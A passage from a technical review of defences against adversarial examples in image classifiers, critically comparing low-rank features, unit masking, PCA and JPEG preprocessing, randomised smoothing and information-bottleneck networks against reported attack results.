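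They also built a network with a bottleneck, a linear layer that can't exceed the chosen rank, at the same position. It was no more robust than the ordinary network and sometimes less. Attackers needed about twice as much noise to make the networks trained with the penalty misclassify half the test images as they needed for either of these. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to how the bottleneck affects training. It multiplies every gradient that passes back through it by a low-rank matrix, which can cancel important directions early on, when the matrix is still poorly trained, whereas the penalty only adds to the gradients. That may be right, but the bottleneck did little harm to clean accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a ResNet-18 with two bottlenecks reached 97.70%, compared with 97.97% for the ordinary network.

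Unlike the bottleneck, the penalty also keeps every representation's length near 1. None of these comparisons separates the effect of length from the effect of rank, so the length term could account for much of the penalty's effect.

Sanyal and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 detailed classes. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other to produce low-rank features. They then projected each network's features onto a few directions and trained a linear classifier on the result. With five directions, the low-rank network reached 72% accuracy and the ordinary one 48%. With all 2,048, they reached 78.1% and 75.6%. Very few dimensions can therefore hold most of the information a classification task needs, if the network is trained to produce low-rank features.

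The low-rank features were slightly worse for telling the 100 detailed classes apart. The linear classifier reached 48% accuracy with them and 52% with the ordinary features. The penalty had removed some information that wasn't needed to predict the training labels, including differences that people would notice.

### Features of fixed length

Ranjan and colleagues constrain only the length of feature vectors and leave the number of dimensions unchanged. They use "compact" in the mathematical sense, meaning closed and bounded. One of their methods rescales each feature vector to a fixed length α before the classifier, which puts all representations on the surface of a sphere. In an illustration with a last layer of two units, the MNIST digits spread across the plane after ordinary training and lie on a circle after rescaling. Their other method, compact convolution, does this in every layer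 by rescaling each patch of the input before applying a filter.

The argument for a bounded feature space is that it limits how far an attack can move a representation. The supporting calculation starts from Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that a perturbation can change a weighted sum of n inputs by an amount proportional to n. Dividing the input by its length, which grows roughly as √n, makes that change grow only as √n. This is correct, but the division shrinks the original image's contribution by the same factor. If a classifier only checks whether a single weighted sum is above zero, dividing by a positive number never changes the result, so an attack that worked before still works. In a deep network, the rescaling can alter what the layers learn, and only experiments can show whether that helps.

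On MNIST, under a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy rose from 31.76% with ordinary convolution to 81.38% with compact convolution, and to 89.73% when the training labels also assigned the correct class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under the one-step attack was about five times the baseline. DeepFool needed perturbations large enough for people to see.

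These attacks are too weak to establish robustness. Both depend on gradients, and rescaling features changes the scale of the class scores, which alone can mask the gradients. DeepFool also greatly overestimated the robustness of Sanyal and colleagues' networks. The results can't show whether the boundaries moved away from the images or the gradients just became harder to use. They also aren't evidence about whether discarding features helps, because this method discards only the length of each vector.

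### Removing the units that an attack moves most

A smaller representation helps only if the right features are removed, so some methods choose which features to remove by how vulnerable they are to attack. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (2019) is based on the conjecture that attacks succeed mainly by distorting a network's hidden features. The method prunes the network and trains it to suppress this distortion. The resulting networks were more robust and used a fraction of the parameters. This result doesn't show that pruning caused the gain, because suppressing the distortion could make a network of any size more robust.

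*Less is More* describes an experiment that does separate selection from training. The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For each attacked image, they compared the 512 activations before the classifier with those of the clean original and set the 50 that had changed most to zero. They chose the 50 separately for each image, so the layer kept its width but lost about a tenth of its activations each time.

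With this masking in both training and testing, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 81.63%, compared with 47.33% for ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 83.18%, compared with 84.68%. The masking requires the clean original, which could be classified directly, so it isn't usable as a defence. The result shows how much a perfect choice of units might improve robustness, but it may overestimate the benefit. PGD uses the true label to choose its perturbation, so the list of units that moved most could reveal something about the label. Such a leak would explain why, in one setting, the masked network scored 89.02% on attacked images, which is higher than ordinary adversarial training scored on clean ones.

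The more informative result came from masking at only one of the two stages:

| Masking | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.68% | 47.33% |
| Training only | 80.31% | 44.66% |
| Testing only | 84.54% | 39.3% |
| Both | 83.18% | 81.63% |

When the researchers removed the units that the attack had disturbed most from a finished, adversarially trained network, robust accuracy fell by eight percentage points and clean accuracy hardly changed. The drop in robust accuracy is the opposite of what step 3 predicts, even though the researchers selected the units based on the actual damage to each image. They infer that the network relied on those units for attacked images, but units that mix robust and fragile signals would produce the same pattern.

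A real defence has no access to the clean image, so the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of the received image. A counter-attack makes this copy in ten small steps, chosen to reduce the total activation in the layer before the classifier. They reasoned that attacks mostly work by switching on features that don't belong there. The network can then mask the 50 units whose activations differ most between the received and altered images, or classify the altered image directly. On CIFAR-10, masking gave 63.4% robust and 82.15% clean accuracy, and classifying the altered image gave 54.63% and 82%.

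Adversarial training accounts for most of these figures, since it reaches 47.33% without any selection. Part of the remaining gain may come from label smoothing, which Ranjan and colleagues also used, because the baseline was trained without it. The gain also depends on when training stops. On CIFAR-100, masking beat the baseline by 4.72 points at the end of training, but by only 2.35 points when the researchers stopped each run at its best epoch on held-out images.

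The bigger doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. The researchers used PGD with 20 and 40 steps, and the extra steps lowered accuracy by only about half a point. They report no adaptive attack. The counter-attack takes the sign of a gradient at each step, and the mask switches units fully on or off, so neither lets useful gradients through. As with the k-winners-take-all defence, an attacker would have to work around this, for example by averaging over many nearby images.

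Most other defences that adjust to each input were less robust than claimed, according to a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others cited in *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023). Singh and colleagues also tested two such defences on top of an adversarially trained network with 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell to 58.70% with one and 57.23% with the other.

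### Keeping the highest-scoring directions

Singh and colleagues proposed a method that is fixed after training and therefore easier to test. It works on any finished network:

1. Compute the features of all the training images in the layer before the classifier.
2. Find the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of the features' covariance matrix. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the features vary along uᵢ.
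3. For each class c, with classifier weights β_c, score every direction by s_c(uᵢ) = λᵢ(β_c·uᵢ)².
4. Keep the K best directions for each class, pool them, and remove everything else from the classifier's weights.

A direction's score is the variance of the features along it, λ, multiplied by the square of the weight the classifier gives it. A direction with λ = 4 and a weight of 1 scores 4, while one with λ = 1 and a weight of 3 scores 9. This score improves on PCA, which ranks directions by variance alone and would prefer the first.

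Singh and colleagues derive the score from a lower bound on how well a set of features still correlates with the label when the images are attacked. The bound is a signal term minus a penalty that grows with the perturbation budget and with the Lipschitz constant of the network's feature layers, the largest factor by which they can stretch the distance between two images. The penalty is the same for all projections onto subspaces of a given size, so the best subspace of that size is the one with the most signal.

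They also prove that the same score measures how much a direction contributes to predictions on clean data. The method therefore discards the least useful directions and relies on these being the fragile ones, which is the further assumption that step 3 needs. This assumption follows from the bound because the bound uses a single Lipschitz constant, as if every direction were equally easy for an attacker to move. The assumption is false in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the average of the weak features is easy to reverse but would get a high score and be kept.

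All the experiments testing the assumption used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 with K = 10. Singh and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 directly on the modified network.

| Original training | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% |
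| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% |
| Adversarial, with TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% |

TRADES is a version of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against stability under attack.

Of the experiments with figures, the one in the first row most closely tests what Shah and colleagues proposed. It shrinks the representation of an ordinary network, and the attacker can see the result. Robust accuracy rose, as they predicted, but 95% of attacked images still fooled the network, and clean accuracy fell by almost seven points. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy rose more, from 0.39% to 9.73%. Steps 3 and 4 both look weak here, because shrinking the representation removed some of the fragile signal but left most of it, and also removed directions that the network needed for some of its accuracy.

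The gain seems to be real, though. The modified network had 10.36% accuracy on perturbations made on the original ordinary network and 4.35% under direct attack, so the direct attack was stronger and there is no sign of masking. Oddly, perturbations made on the modified PGD-trained network reduced the original's accuracy to 34.80%, while attacking the original directly reduced it only to 42.20%. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that their network generates stronger attacks. It also means that the direct attack had overstated the original network's robustness, so the gain of about one point in the table is the difference between two upper bounds that are not equally tight.

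AutoAttack gives a fairer comparison. On a larger network adversarially trained with extra data, the method raised robust accuracy from 59.53% to 60.72% with K = 10, and to 61.02% with K = 20. Clean accuracy fell from 89.69% to 89.60%. On CIFAR-100, another network's robust accuracy rose from 31.08% to 31.29% with K = 100, and to 31.91% with K = 115. Evidently, a few low-scoring directions still do slightly more harm than good after adversarial training, and removing them adds no computation at test time.

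### How the gains depend on the attack

The table below gives the lowest robust accuracy reported for each network at the stated budget, which is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 except in the first row. Rows 1, 2, 3 and 5 start from ordinary training, and rows 4 and 6 start from adversarial training.

| Experiment | What was compressed | Strongest attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
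| Ranjan and colleagues, MNIST at 0.3 | Length of features, not their number | One gradient step | – | 31.8% → 81.4% | No |
| Sanyal and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Rank of two layers | PGD, 20 steps | 94.6% → 94.5% | 26.7% → 37.6% | No |
| Sanyal and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Rank of one layer | Transferred PGD, 20 steps | 95.4% → 95.4% | 31.0% → 56.8% | No |
| *Less is More*, ResNet-18 | 50 of 512 units, chosen per image | PGD, 40 steps | 84.7% → 82.2% | 47.0% → 62.9% | No |
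| Singh and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Directions read by the classifier | PGD, 40 steps | 95.3% → 88.5% | 1.0% → 4.4% | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues, larger network | Directions read by the classifier | AutoAttack | 89.7% → 89.6% | 59.5% → 61.0% | Yes |

The large gains all come from the experiments with weaker attacks, and the baselines show how weak some of these attacks were. Sanyal and colleagues' PGD attack left an undefended ResNet-18 with 26.7% robust accuracy, while Singh and colleagues' PGD attack left the same architecture with 1.02% at the same budget. That difference of about 26 points is larger than the 11 points that the low-rank penalty added.

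The methods differ too much for attack strength alone to explain the different results. Sanyal and colleagues retrained the entire network, which can change the features themselves, while Singh and colleagues edited only the final weights and could at best select among existing features. A low-rank penalty might still do better than 4.4% under AutoAttack. But Singh and colleagues' result is the better guide to shrinking a pretrained network, because there too the layers that produce the fragile features stay unchanged.

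## Compressing the image before classification

Shrinking the feature layer acts late in the network, after earlier layers may already have mixed fragile and robust signals. A defender can instead compress every image with a fixed step before it reaches the network. There are three common methods. Projection onto principal components keeps only the directions in which training images vary most. JPEG coding discards some fine detail. Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels.

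### What a fixed step removes

Suppose that images have only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. These are uncorrelated, have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and predict the label equally well. A classifier fitted by least squares gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 10, so both have the same influence on its score, x₁ + 10x₂. The sign of the score decides the class.

An image at (1, 0.1) has a score of 2. The shortest ℓ2 attack that brings the score to zero changes the image by (−0.02, −0.198), which has a length of 0.2. If the defender deletes the second coordinate and classifies by the sign of the first, only the −0.02 change remains. The image is then at 0.98, far from the new boundary at zero.

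An attacker who knows about the projection will change only the first coordinate. The projection leaves a change of (−1, 0) intact, so the image still reaches the boundary. The projection has therefore made this image five times harder to fool, but not safe. Some other images become easier to fool. At (0.05, 0.3), the shortest attack had a length of 0.30 before the projection and 0.05 after it. The projection alone changes the class of an image at (−0.1, 0.2), without any attack.

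In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) use the same reasoning to justify using PCA. A direction with little variance needs a large weight to have any influence, and attackers exploit large weights. In a linear classifier for MNIST digits, they found that many of the components with the lowest variance had large weights, although the first component, which had the most variance, had the largest weight. A network's first layer is also linear, so it could in principle learn such a projection, but ordinary training doesn't favor one.

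JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns. A perturbation vanishes if every strength still rounds to the same multiple as it would without the perturbation.

Reducing the colour depth rounds pixel values in a similar way. With eight levels per colour, neighbouring levels are about 36 brightness steps apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, changing one by 8 steps alters its rounded value only 22% of the time, but the rounded value then jumps by 36, so the average change is still about 8 steps. An attacker can make the average change larger by perturbing pixels whose values are close to a rounding threshold.

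Rounding also interferes with the attacker's calculations. A rounded value stays constant under tiny changes, so its gradient is almost always zero, which causes gradient masking. Projection is linear and doesn't mask gradients, so an attacker can treat it as an extra first layer of the network.

### Early gains and stronger attacks

Bhagoji and colleagues trained classifiers on projected MNIST digits and measured how often attacks succeeded, both when the attacker knew about the projection and when the attacker did not.

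| Classifier | ℓ2 budget | Attack success without projection | With projection, attacker unaware | With projection, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 80 components | 0.5 | 99% | 2% | 19.8% |
| Small network, 40 components | 1.0 | 65% | – | 29.5% |
| Small network, 40 components | 1.5 | 90% | – | 63.8% |

Clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.6% for the linear classifier and from 97.5% to 96.7% for the network. The linear classifier's gain in robustness is real, because a formula gives the shortest possible ℓ2 attack on it. For the network, Bhagoji and colleagues used an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and a better search might find a smaller one.

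The robustness gain from PCA projection was only marginal on a convolutional network, the type people normally use for images. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that PCA removes local detail that convolutional layers need.

A single-step attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 succeeded 72.4% of the time without a defence, 39.2% when only 40 components were kept, and 34.4% when the low-variance components were shrunk instead of deleted. Shrinking also reduced clean accuracy less than deletion did. These results fit the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training reduces the weight on a fragile direction without removing it.

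Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing, which uses colour-depth reduction and smoothing to detect attacks. Their detector compares the network's predictions before and after squeezing an image, and rejects the image if they differ too much. It had high detection rates against the attacks of the time. However, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that an attacker who knows about the squeezing methods can defeat each of them, as well as the detector that combines them. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that simply increasing the strength of two existing attacks was enough to evade the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with minimal visible distortion. This is probably because squeezing reverses a perturbation that only just crosses the decision boundary, while a stronger one gives the same wrong answer before and after squeezing.

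In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods, three of which used PCA. They wrote a new loss function for each method so that gradient descent would search for an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector. All ten methods failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, none forced the attacker to make visible changes.

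Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties that supposedly distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images are not intrinsic to adversarial examples. An attack may leave unusual traces in the low-variance components simply because its loss does not penalize them. Carlini and Wagner also warned against testing only on MNIST, where defences seem to work better than on CIFAR-10. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), lists among their lessons that defences that directly manipulate raw pixel values are ineffective.

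The rounding in image compression leaves attackers without useful gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this in 2018 by approximating the gradient. Their attack applies the real compression when it computes the network's prediction, but computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. This works because a compressed image looks much like the original, so a change that raises the loss for one usually raises it for the other. Attackers can therefore get past JPEG coding and colour-depth reduction without knowing the derivative of either.

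### Guarantees from noise in a subspace

A proof can settle what a series of attacks can't. Randomised smoothing is a way to obtain one for almost any network. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the network gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the next most common with probability p_B, no perturbation shorter than

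$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

in ℓ2 norm can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the defender has to estimate the two probabilities from a finite number of copies. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a guarantee at least that large.

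More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, eased this conflict by adding the noise and then projecting each 1,024-value colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image onto its top 200 principal components. The images lose little, because most of their variance lies in those components. The noise is equally strong in all 1,024 directions, so its typical length falls from 32σ to about 14σ. The defender can therefore raise σ by a factor of up to √(1024/200), or 2.26, before the noise reaching the network is as large as it would be without the projection.

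In practice, Awasthi and colleagues got the best results with half that factor, which makes σ only 13% larger than in the method they compared against. At that setting, the network receives about half as much noise in total. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from making the noisy images easier to classify rather than from the larger σ.

The comparison method, the leading one at the time, combined smoothing with adversarial training. Awasthi and colleagues trained their own ResNet-32 networks in the same way, apart from the projection and the noise level. When both methods reached a certified accuracy of at least 35% at a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the earlier method had a clean accuracy of about 50% and the new one about 65%. The earlier method did better at very small radii because the projection reduces accuracy somewhat.

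This result is good evidence that discarding low-variance directions can help, and no future attack can undo that benefit within the certified radius. But the guarantee comes from the smoothing, so a projection followed by an ordinary network doesn't have one. Compression only makes the guarantee easier to obtain.

Projection can also improve guarantees against ℓ∞ attacks. A perturbation that changes each of n values by at most ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√n, so an ℓ2 guarantee normally has to be divided by √n, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. If the classifier sees only a projection Π of the image, only the part of the perturbation that survives Π matters. The divisor then becomes

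$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to 2} = \max_{\|x\|_\infty \le 1} \|\Pi x\|_2$$

This number is always between the square root of the projection's rank and √n. It is hard to compute exactly, so Awasthi and colleagues developed a fast algorithm that gives a provable upper bound. They then searched for a projection that had a small bound but kept most of the images' content, and found one with a bound of 30.2. With this projection, the same ℓ2 guarantee gives an ℓ∞ radius 1.8 times as large.

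However, this ℓ∞ guarantee applies to DCT coefficients, not pixels, so it can't be compared with the usual pixel budget of 8/255. Brightening every value in one channel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes a single DCT coefficient by 1.0. With the improved divisor, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.033 per coefficient. Awasthi and colleagues argue that limits on DCT coefficients are still useful, because people can see a large change to one coefficient even when each pixel changes little.

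### Sparse components

An ordinary principal component usually combines nearly all the pixels in an image, while sparse PCA produces components that each use only a few. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares the two methods as a step before classification.

Their guarantee covers a linear classifier with two classes. Let W be the projection, u the classifier's weights on the projected image, b a constant and y the label, which is 1 or −1. The margin is m(x) = y(uᵀWx + b), and the classifier is right when it is positive. The classifier is also linear in the original image, with weights Wᵀu, so the earlier formulas for linear classifiers give the certified radii:

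$$\varepsilon_\infty = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_2}$$

With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the winning class against each of the others.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity makes the denominators smaller. This is often true for ℓ∞ attacks, where the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights. On MNIST, their sparse components kept about 5% of the weights, or 39 of 784 pixels. The absolute weights of a component of length 1 add up to 28 if it is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, and to about 6 if it is spread evenly over 39. But the margin may shrink too. If all 784 pixels carried an equally strong signal, the radius would stay the same, as in the earlier comparison between reading one coordinate and summing them all. Sparsity helps when the selected pixels carry more signal than the rest, and the researchers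 acknowledge that their theory does not guarantee the margin.

The argument is weaker for ℓ2 attacks. In this formulation, sparse and ordinary components both have length 1, so dropping pixels does not by itself reduce the ℓ2 denominator.

The experiments used a small nonlinear network trained on 100 to 200 components from either ordinary or sparse PCA, without adversarial training. Under a one-step attack on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At a budget of 0.2, it was near chance with ordinary components and around 70% with sparse ones. The gap was even clearer under 40 steps of PGD. With either kind of PCA, keeping more components raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robustness, as expected from the compression argument.

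The second task was to tell aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Sparse components did better again, though accuracy was lower overall. The advantage was slight under an attack that uses only the network's outputs.

Steunou and colleagues did not include a network trained on uncompressed images, so their results show that sparse components are better than ordinary ones, but not that either is better than no compression. They also gave no certified accuracies, and their exact certificate doesn't cover the nonlinear network they attacked. MNIST is an especially favourable test for this method because large parts of every image are blank. Separating two dissimilar classes is much easier than the usual ten-class task, and guessing already gives 50% accuracy.

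### Image size and JPEG

The simplest way to compress an image is to shrink it. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. They used three datasets: vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated images that the network had to trace to one of ten generators. They combined four network architectures with four treatments: no defence, JPEG coding, denoising, and adversarial training. For each network, they measured how large a change was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

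The ResNet-50 results below are root-mean-square changes per pixel value, converted from the reported mean squared errors to brightness steps out of 255.

| Images | Size | No defence | JPEG | Denoising | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 64 × 64 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 4.53 |
| Food | 400 × 400 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.92 |
| AI-generated | 64 × 64 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
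| AI-generated | 400 × 400 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Fooling a network took smaller changes per pixel value on larger images. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the mean squared error needed to fool the most robust network fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated images. However, the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total ℓ2 length of the change can still grow. It rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the most robust food classifier, but fell from about 0.29 to 0.16 for the undefended ResNet-50 on AI-generated images. The effect of high resolution on robustness at a fixed ℓ2 budget therefore depends on the network and the task.

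One architecture helps explain the trend. It used a frozen OpenAI image encoder that resizes every input to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network's input size stayed the same. Without a defence, the change needed to fool it on food images still fell from 0.51 to 0.20 brightness steps as the original images got larger. Small images seem safer partly because they restrict the attacker to coarse patterns.

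A defender can shrink large images before classification by averaging each block of pixels. This removes any part of a perturbation that cancels out within a block. The mean squared change in the averaged image can't exceed that in the original, so an attacker must change the large image at least as much per pixel as they would need to change the small image directly. Common resizing methods that use only a few pixels from each block don't have this property. The drawback of shrinking images is lower clean accuracy, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues typically found for small images. At very small perturbations, the networks for larger images could still have higher robust accuracy.

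JPEG coding helped far less than adversarial training in most cases. For ResNet-50 on small food images, JPEG raised the change needed to fool the network by 17%, while adversarial training raised it almost fivefold. On large food images, JPEG made the network slightly easier to fool. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size.

The exception was the largest AI-generated images, where the frozen encoder with JPEG did best. Fooling it took a change of 0.45 brightness steps, compared with 0.06 without a defence and 0.25 with adversarial training. Image generators probably differ in fine traces that people don't notice, and a network trained on JPEG-coded images has to rely on coarser ones. If so, this is the kind of gain the compression argument predicts, on a task with an unusual number of fragile features. But the result may overstate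 JPEG's benefit, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not explain how their attack handled JPEG's rounding, which can mask gradients.

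## Limiting the information a representation carries

PCA and JPEG coding discard the same kinds of detail whatever the labels are, whereas a network with an information bottleneck learns what to discard. The bottleneck penalizes every bit the representation carries about the image, which favors dropping whatever doesn't help predict the label.

### Counting bits

The mutual information between an image X and its representation Z, or how much one reveals about the other, is

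$$I(Z;X) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

Identifying one of eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs, takes three bits. A representation Z that gives each photograph X its own code therefore has I(Z;X) = 3 bits. A representation that records only "cat" or "dog" narrows the eight photographs to four, so it has I(Z;X) = 1 bit. Both determine the label Y, so I(Z;Y) = 1 bit for each. If the second representation recorded the wrong animal 10% of the time, its I(Z;Y) would fall to 0.53 bits.

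Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. Its objective is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

where β sets the price of a bit. With β = 0.1, the full code scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the cat-or-dog code scores 0.9, so the shorter code wins. If β is above 1, the best representation is one that never changes, because a bit about the image costs more than it can ever earn.

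### Training with noise

Computing I(Z;X) for a neural network is usually impractical, because it requires the distribution of Z over all possible images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced the objective with a bound that a network can be trained on. Their method, known as VIB, works as follows:

1. For each image, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every unit in the bottleneck layer.
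2. The unit's value is z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
3. A classifier predicts the label from the noisy values.
4. The loss adds the usual classification error to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the image's noisy distribution and a fixed standard normal distribution.

For one unit, the divergence is

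$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero divergence and carries no information about the image. If a unit has μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some image, its divergence for that image is 3.8 natural units, or about 5.5 bits. The divergence averaged over all images is at least I(Z;X), so reducing it limits how much information Z can carry about X. The classification error similarly gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y).

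On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used a bottleneck of 256 units. Their best networks carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image and had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. When β was so large that the layer carried less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the network could no longer distinguish all ten digits and the error rate rose sharply. A small number of bits was enough for accuracy, which is encouraging for step 4.

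### The first robustness results

Alemi and colleagues expected noise to stop small, idiosyncratic perturbations from getting through the bottleneck. They attacked the MNIST networks with a single gradient step and with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, measured in ℓ2 distance. The optimisation attack left ordinary networks with 0% accuracy. VIB networks did significantly better over a broad range of β.

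Two details of that result count against the compression explanation. The networks were surprisingly robust even as β approached zero, where the penalty hardly limits information. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical form of their classifier, which is approximately quadratic. The attack also had no fixed limit on perturbation size, yet it often failed to turn a 0 into a 1 within its allotted steps. Athalye and colleagues list such failures among the signs of gradient masking.

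For ImageNet, "Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" trained a new network with a bottleneck on the 1,536 features that a pretrained Inception-ResNet-v2 computes before its classifier. With β = 0.01, the new network classified 80.12% of images correctly using about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, it reached only 78.87% using over 10,000 bits. The paper also tested an attack that altered 30 correctly classified images to get them labeled "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded on the networks without a bottleneck, but on only 17 images for the bottleneck network. The average ℓ2 change was 43.3 for the bottleneck network, 6.5 for the same design without a bottleneck, and 14.4 for the original network.

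All 30 attacks still changed the VIB network's answer, so an attacker who would have accepted any wrong label would have succeeded every time. The larger perturbations are a more promising sign of robustness, but a masked gradient also makes an attack use a larger perturbation than it needs.

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) introduced a variant, CEB, based on the hypothesis that networks generalise poorly to attacks partly because they retain too much information about the training data. It splits the information about the image into two parts:

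$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X \mid Y)$$

The second part is what the representation reveals about the image beyond its label. In the cat-and-dog example, both codes carry 1 bit about the label, but the full code carries 2 more bits, so CEB would penalize only the full code. In the simplest version, training adds standard normal noise to the layer before the classifier and learns a centre μ_y for each class. The average penalty is then proportional to the squared distance between an image's noise-free representation and the centre of its class. CEB therefore produces tight class clusters, which is another meaning of "compact". A setting ρ controls the penalty's strength, and lower values compress more.

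In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained large residual networks on CIFAR-10 with this penalty and no adversarial training. Clean accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.1%. Under 20 steps of ℓ∞ PGD, many of the networks were more robust than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 46% robust accuracy. A network without the bottleneck had 8% robust accuracy. Robustness generally rose as ρ fell, which strengthens the penalty, until training failed at the strongest penalties and the networks did no better than guessing.

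On ImageNet, the bottleneck raised a ResNet-152's accuracy from 0.09% to 17.09% under a PGD attack targeting a randomly chosen wrong label. Most ResNet-50 networks stayed below 1%.

The ℓ2 results suggest that the attack was too weak for the CIFAR-10 result to show that compression can replace adversarial training without reducing clean accuracy. Fischer and Alemi chose an ℓ2 attack that cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 45.7%. Under the same attack, the undefended network kept 66% and CEB networks kept over 80%. Fischer and Alemi conclude that adversarial training failed to generalise to the ℓ2 norm. A more likely explanation is that PGD failed to find the undefended network's adversarial examples, since Ilyas and colleagues reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0% with an ℓ2 budget of only 0.5.

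The gain also depended on the architecture. Fischer and Alemi removed batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training. CEB networks of the same size that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

### Stronger attacks

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of bottleneck for gradient masking. Alemi, who had helped develop both, was a co-author.

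On MNIST, they reproduced VIB's large advantage under the one-step attack. But some networks still classified more than 10% of images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image the same solid grey and so reduce any classifier to guessing. The one-step attack had therefore failed to find perturbations that would have lowered accuracy further.

Korshunova and colleagues next ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.2, and repeated the attack from different random starting points. They counted an image as correctly classified only if every attempt failed. As they added restarts, the VIB networks' robust accuracy fell to zero. With a budget of 0.1, enough restarts made the VIB networks less robust than the ordinary one. The need for restarts is a sign of gradient masking, because it means the gradient at most starting points doesn't lead to nearby adversarial examples.

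On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck was placed on top of a ResNet-18, and the first test was the usual single run of 20-step PGD. Some undefended networks exceeded the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported after adversarial training. So this attack can't be used to tell a robust network from an undefended one, at least for networks trained this way.

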